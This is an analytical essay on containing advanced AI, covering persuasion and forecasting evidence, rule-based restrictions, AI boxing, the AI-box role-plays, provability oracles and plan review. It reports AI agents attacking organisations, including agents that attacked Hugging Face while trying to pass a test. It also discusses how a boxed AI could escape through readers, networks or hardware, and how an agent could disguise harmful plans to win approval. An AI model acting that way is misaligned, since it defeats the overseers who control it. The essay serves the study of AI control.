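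These results contradict the broader suggestion that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations between strangers. They don't test the prediction about self-interest, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and £1 is much less than the £20 that Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed as a test. A real test would have to persuade people to do something they'd regret, and getting ethics approval for that would be hard.

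The choice of AI model and measure probably matters too. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2%, so it was about level with the humans. But raters judged who had argued better, and a speaker can win a debate without changing anyone's mind.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to a fair test, because forecasts can be scored against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its Pro Forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

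| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Was the humans' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer comparison is the best match for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because it used a team of ten people. The team of bots had almost caught up with the team of Pros. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, so some bots did better than some Pros. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass its Pros by mid-2027.

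AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, which an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is impressive, but the humans entered as individuals, and one season is a small sample. During the contest, a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI companies involved, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

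A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that results from 2024 are no substitute for live competition. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

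Some of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Entrants see the price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entrants and found that none of them, human or AI, reliably did better than copying the price. The leading AI system and the superforecasters came closest.

This could mean that market prices are already nearly as accurate as forecasts can be, or that the test has too few questions to detect a small advantage. The first explanation would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since a market is a large team of people with a simple tool. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which suggests that some prices were badly wrong. But his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and among enough traders, someone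 will get an extraordinary return by luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example themselves, but the evidence there is the weakest. The day before the American elections of November 2026, Good Judgment recorded its superforecasters' predictions for 16 Senate races and the prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters an average error score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters scored better whichever way it went. No AI system took part under its own name. AI may still have influenced the prices, because The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes Polymarket and Kalshi as "becoming inundated by AI use". Sixteen races on one day are also a very small sample, since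 a national swing can affect all of them at once.

An agent making plans has to forecast what would happen if it did one thing and not another, and most forecasts in these contests are not of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

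The prediction about forecasting has held so far, though it looks less safe than it did in 2025. We'd expect AI to tie with the best human teams if everyone were approaching the same ceiling, but we'd also expect a tie for a season or two if AI were overtaking people, as chess programs did in the 1990s. Later seasons should help to distinguish these explanations, because a ceiling would make the bots' scores level off near zero.

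### Ceilings don't produce lists

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can forecast elections much better than a good human team, people still couldn't list everything a smarter agent might do to influence one. A limit on prediction limits how sure the agent can be that a plan will work, but it doesn't reduce the number of plans it could try. A scammer who sends a million emails can't predict who will reply and doesn't need to. Chaos also makes the agent harder to guard, because the people guarding it can't trace the distant consequences of its actions either.

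Having a huge number of strategies doesn't guarantee that an agent can achieve a great deal. Nobody could list all the systems lottery players use to choose their numbers, from birthdays to dreams, but in a fair draw every ticket has the same chance of winning. Similarly, nobody could list all the 294-word messages an AI might send to a voter, but the ones that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved opinions by about 13 points on the day and about 2 points after several months.

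The AI persuader's main strategy, giving people a lot of facts very quickly, was also easy to describe. The debaters had read its instructions and studied what it would say but still couldn't match it. An agent can therefore beat people who know its strategy well.

For the thesis about rich domains, the important question is whether people know a reliable ceiling on performance. Experiments can't easily supply one, because they show only that the ceiling is at least as high as the best performance so far. A better system may raise that figure, as happened when chess engines improved at playing a rook down. Heninger could put a firm limit on pinball because he could calculate how fast the errors grow. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how far a person can be persuaded or how well anyone could forecast an election.

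## What follows for boxing and for safety by rules

Boxes and rules won't necessarily fail just because people can't list a smarter agent's strategies, as the harmless chess program shows. Rules fail only if the agent picks a harmful strategy that they leave out, and a box fails only if some strategy has a harmful effect outside it.

### Rules that block 99% of harmful plans

Imagine an agent that can choose among 1,000,000 plans, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its rules forbid 99% of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones, so 100 harmful plans remain. If the agent picked a permitted plan at random, the chance of harm would be

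100 / 990,100 ≈ 0.01%.

But an agent with a goal looks for the plan that works best. Suppose the 1,000 most effective plans include 500 harmful ones, and all 100 of the harmful plans that the rules missed are among them. The rules remove the other 400, which leaves 600 permitted plans in this group. If each is equally likely to be the best, the chance of harm is

100 / 600 ≈ 17%.

The risk is over 1,600 times higher, though the rules haven't changed. The increase comes from assuming both that harm is much more common among the most effective plans than among plans in general, and that the rules caught the ineffective harmful plans but missed the effective ones. The table shows the chance that the best permitted plan is harmful, with and without each assumption.

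| Harmful plans among the 1,000 most effective | Rules miss harmful plans at random | Rules miss the most effective harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the same share as elsewhere | 0.01% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 17% |

Either assumption alone raises the risk to 1%, and both together raise it to 17%. Even a 1% risk would be serious for an agent that makes many such choices. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one harmful plan would be about 63%.

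The argument against rules therefore depends on the premise that effective plans are the ones people fail to imagine. This isn't obvious, because people who write rules usually worry most about the plans most likely to work. If the 100 missed plans were all outside the top 1,000, the agent's best plan would never be harmful. Knowing that a set of rules blocks 99% of harmful plans thus tells us almost nothing about whether it is safe.

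Some evidence supports the premise. AlphaGo estimated that experts were less likely to play move 37 than someone placing stones at random. However, the AI agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 mostly used methods that experts knew. The premise can still be true when the missing plans are familiar, because the calculation is the same whether nobody imagined a plan or somebody forgot to forbid it.

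Better rules would help. If they blocked 99.9% of the harmful plans, only ten would remain, and the 17% would fall to about 2%. But a smarter agent can also think of more plans, and rules written for the old plans may not cover the new ones.

### Why the gaps may be near the best plans

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect rules to miss effective plans. Whatever would make a blocked plan work probably makes very similar plans work too, including some the rule doesn't cover.

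The wiki illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it gets smarter, it thinks of giving people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts designing a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin. After the last fix, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, once it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

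In symbols, the AI has a measure of success *U*, and its best plan *X* turns out to be bad. The programmers subtract a penalty *P* that covers *X*, so the AI now maximises *U* − *P*. Its behaviour looks fine until it can think of more options, and then its best plan is one similar to *X* that *P* doesn't cover.

This needs three conditions:

- the AI searches in a way that would lead it to a similar option when one is blocked;
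- the domain is too rich for people to describe all the similar options correctly;
- people can't tell the AI exactly what they value.

A chess program doesn't meet the last condition, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly and so don't need to forbid bad moves one by one. Arbital describes a hypothetical early program so bad that it keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbade that, it might start throwing the queen onto the left edge.

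Something similar to the invented heroin story happened with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. According to an account quoted by a reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the game required players to keep part of their fleet's tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko considered using warships as tenders, which proved useful when ships at the front were damaged and helped prompt a rule change. The reader says Eurisko got around such changes several times.

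One possible solution is for an AI to learn the general idea behind the rules. The same post leaves open whether people could supply enough examples for an AI to work out very different restrictions by itself, such as not imprisoning small children. It also raises the worry that the AI might learn to manipulate whoever supplies the examples. Arbital's view is pessimistic because a concept that seems simple to people can be very complicated. For example, the set of poisonous molecules has no simple chemical description, even though "poisonous" is a single word.

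Another objection appears in the comments on Arbital's page, from a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks nobody sensible will build an AI that maximises one thing subject to a list of exclusions, because such a design "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky agrees that the design is bad, but they disagree about whether better designs would have the same problem. Yudkowsky expects it in any system that searches hard enough over a rich domain.

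### What a list of permitted actions costs

Arbital recommends having AIs work from a list of permitted strategies instead of a list of forbidden ones. If people forget to permit a good strategy, they lose only its benefits, whereas an agent may carry out a harmful strategy that they forgot to forbid.

Those losses could be large. Suppose people have time to examine 1,000 of the million plans, and permit only those they find harmless. If they choose without knowing which plans work best, their list has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 500 harmless plans in the top group. The chance is lower still if people are especially bad at thinking of effective plans, which is the same premise that makes forbidden lists dangerous.

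A permitted list can name single actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, instead of whole plans, and let the agent combine them. This recovers much of the usefulness but also much of the danger. An agent with 100 permitted actions and 20 steps has 100^20, or 10^40, possible sequences, too many to check. "Send an email" also covers every email anyone could write. People can then trust the list only if they know a general fact that rules out harm from every combination, as they know that no series of legal chess moves will start a fire.

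### The openings in a box

An AI in a box can affect the outside world through the people who read its output, through a network, or through the physical effects of its hardware.

The network is the easiest of these to deal with, because people can leave it out. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that companies build insecure boxes, but only weak evidence that nobody could build a secure one.

The hardware is harder to secure, because every computer gives off heat and radio waves. Engineers can shield against known effects, but they can't test for causes nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky leaves open whether people can reasonably rule out an AI using unknown physics from inside a sandbox, a program that isolates it from the rest of the computer. He also asks whether the remaining physical effects would give the AI any useful options.

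An AI is useless if no one can read its output, and Arbital classes human psychology as a rich domain. Restricting what reaches the reader may help. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. But changing someone's mind about a policy is very different from persuading a guard to release an AI.

### The AI-box role-plays

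In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that a guard's determination isn't enough to contain an AI. He played a boxed AI, and the gatekeeper was somebody who thought that nothing an AI could say would persuade them to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper didn't release him. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

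After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, because the release has to be voluntary. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

He later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He says in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. That left him with three wins out of five. Even if the games had been a fair sample of similar contests, the 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%.

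The early gatekeepers weren't a fair sample, because they were volunteers who were already interested in the subject and knew that letting Yudkowsky out would hurt nobody. He kept the transcripts secret so that people couldn't read them and claim that they would have resisted. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers took the game seriously, or telling whether an argument that worked on them would have worked on someone guarding a dangerous machine. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

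The rules also exclude some of the best defences. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a player's loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One reader said that with a real AI, they would often want to think overnight and consult other smart people. The game allows neither, but a laboratory could require both and ensure that no single person can release the AI.

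The games do undermine one argument for boxing. Russell and McFadzean couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them, and then a human persuaded them. Someone's failure to think of a convincing argument is therefore poor evidence that none exists. But the games don't show how often a gatekeeper would give in, or that a superintelligence could persuade everyone.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

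The philosopher David Chalmers considered putting the AI in a simulated world that it would mistake for all of reality. Nothing from outside would enter the simulation, and the AI would have no way to leave it. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk he gave, Chalmers thought this was the safest route to superintelligence.

Chalmers was more doubtful in print the following year, concluding that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". People must at least observe the AI for it to be any use, and whatever they observe affects them. They can also choose to let it out, so the AI could escape by making them want to. To prevent this, they would have to keep the AI from learning about them. But they designed its world, and a clever enough AI might notice signs of design.

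Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. But his argument shows only that some information must get out, which could be anything from a single yes or no to a library of books written to persuade the reader. It doesn't show that the information is always enough to control the person who sees it.

Chalmers still recommends simulated worlds for earlier AIs, which would be less able to escape. He suggests giving those worlds a simple physics and running the AIs' minds on separate software. An AI that examined its simulated body would then find no brain, which would make it harder for the AI to improve itself. Chalmers thinks it would probably come to believe that its mind wasn't physical. If people didn't like what they saw, they could slow the simulation down. He thinks switching it off might not be an option, because it would be a form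 of genocide if the AIs were conscious.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's most restricted box shows how little information an AI could release and still be of some use. He reaches it through an imaginary argument between Alice, who likes boxes, and Bob, who doesn't. Alice begins by putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob keeps finding problems, and Alice keeps tightening the box, until they arrive at this:

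1. People choose a mathematical statement in advance.
2. The AI looks for a proof of it from the standard axioms of set theory.
3. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Nobody reads the proof.
4. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the checker.

Bob agrees that this might work. If the checker has no mistakes, the AI can't get a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, so people can trust a 1 without knowing anything about the AI's goals. A 0 shows very little, because the AI can withhold a proof.

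The oracle is safe mainly because computers can check proofs, not because its output is tiny. Earlier in the argument, Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would be better for the world. That answer is also only one bit, but Bob rejects the idea because a hostile AI could choose the policy that suits it. People already use computers to check proofs, but nobody has a program that checks whether a policy is good.

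Bob's remaining complaint is that the oracle is useless, because researchers are rarely in the position of knowing exactly which theorem they need and lacking only the proof. He guesses that it would have advanced his own field, the mathematics of AI alignment, by perhaps a week or a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well, but then people would be reading its ideas again, and Bob fears that it could slip something harmful into them.

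Calling the oracle "useless" is too strong for ordinary purposes. Alice points out that it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob wants something that would protect the world from other dangerous AIs, a standard that almost nothing people have ever built would meet.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* tries to meet that standard with a similar box. It suggests that people could use interactive proofs to safely get a boxed AI to solve mathematically specified problems. In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a much more powerful prover a series of partly random questions, which will almost certainly expose a false claim. This lets people check some answers whose ordinary proofs would be far too long. But someone still has to translate a real-world problem into a mathematical one, and the checker can't tell whether they did so correctly.

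Such machines also have a more modest use. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that "oracle" can mean either a superintelligence that only answers questions or a component that other software consults about one subject. A component that proves theorems can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a global catastrophe.

### 20% or 80%

Yudkowsky leaves open how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that a sandbox without a rich output channel had contained an AI. He asks whether the highest reasonable figure is more like 20% or 80%.

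Even 80% confidence leaves a one in five chance of failure, and it is hard to reach. Someone who was 93% sure about each of the three channels, independently, would be only about 80% sure of the whole box.

But people can use a box alongside other protections. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, and a hostile AI would cause a disaster unless the box held. An 80% reliable box would reduce the chance of disaster to 2%, while a 20% reliable one would reduce it only to 8%. This benefit disappears if the box encourages people to take enough extra risk. If they use it to run an AI with a 50% chance of being hostile, the chance of disaster is back to 10%, even with the better box.

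### Limiting effects instead of foreseeing strategies

The best reply to the argument against boxing is that a box only needs to limit effects. A prison wall stops a prisoner from walking out whatever his reason, and the architect doesn't have to think of the possible reasons. The designers of the provability oracle likewise don't have to know how the AI searches for proofs. The theorem that no algorithm can solve the harming problem doesn't rule out such a box, since nobody has to predict what the program inside will do.

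People who box an agent need to know every way it could affect the outside world, but they don't need to know its strategies. The list of ways is much shorter for a machine with one output than for a robot in a city. People can still get the list wrong, as OpenAI did when it relied on a package service with undiscovered flaws.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that most useful AI could work within limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that people get superintelligent abilities from many services, each performing a particular task, rather than from a single agent with broad goals. He maintains that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that restricting a system's resources and information restricts what it can do. He gives the example of a language translation system, which could be far better than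 any human translator and draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, but still only translate.

Drexler challenges the assumption that an advanced AI will be searching for ways to affect the world. An AI translator's output can convey a lot of information to human readers, but the translator isn't choosing its words to get anything from them. If Drexler is right, people could get much of the usefulness of a superintelligence without giving any one system a reason to look for loopholes.

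However, a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded methods. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when their task was only to pass a test. Drexler's approach would have required limits on their resources as well as their task, for example a closed network. He thinks the approach would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling general AI agents. He also thinks AI services would bring "ample risks" of their own, including that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent.

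How well a box works also depends on how capable the AI is. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that people who work on AI alignment have doubted boxing mainly because an AI might use strategies people couldn't invent or recognise. He thinks restricting an AI's options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, because people have a better chance of noticing what those systems are doing.

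Yampolskiy (2020) goes further in *On Controllability of AI* and says it is generally agreed that restricting an AI's abilities is "at best" a temporary measure. He considers the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that saying people cannot do something is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of. The claim that every box must fail is one such claim, and the provability oracle may be a counterexample.

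### Approving plans by reading them

People could also let an AI propose any plan but carry out only those they approve, provided they can recognise the harmful ones.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't judge the consequences of an AI's output by looking at it, because the output has its real consequences only after passing through the world, a huge domain that people only partly understand. He also thinks that no plan simple enough for people to check would be powerful enough to save the world. But he doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he lists is impossible to overcome in principle. He thinks people could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but that they won't get either.

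In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. But he calls the claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program. But if an AI points to a line and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it.

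The example works well because the AI is claiming that a bug exists, and one failure is enough to prove it. Someone approving a plan needs to know that it contains nothing harmful, and no single observation proves that. A programmer who has confirmed ten bugs still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh. Checking is therefore easier than inventing for some claims and harder for others. A programmer can easily write a program that stops by sticking to methods she understands, but it can be very hard for her to tell whether somebody else's program will stop, because it may use methods she doesn't understand.

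People in research and development also test proposals as well as read them. Researchers test a drug on cells, then animals, then small groups of people, and most candidates fail. This supports Christiano's position if an AI's plan can go through similar trials. It doesn't help much with plans that can only be tried once, which are the ones Yudkowsky worries about most.

In the invented example, the rules left a 17% chance that the agent's best plan was harmful. If a reviewer then rejects 90% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones, the chance that an approved plan is harmful falls to about 2%. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, as with a strategy that works through causes she doesn't know, the chance stays at 17%. The 2% figure also depends on the agent not trying to get past her. An agent that wanted her approval could look for harmful plans that seem harmless, and her mistakes would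 then matter in the same way as gaps in the rules.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces the author's disagreements with Christiano about AI mainly, and only probably, to different views on how easy it is to check answers. One reader found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Another participant in the discussion thought this was very testable but would take a lot of work, since someone would have to investigate many supposedly good solutions in depth to find what their buyers and reviewers had missed.
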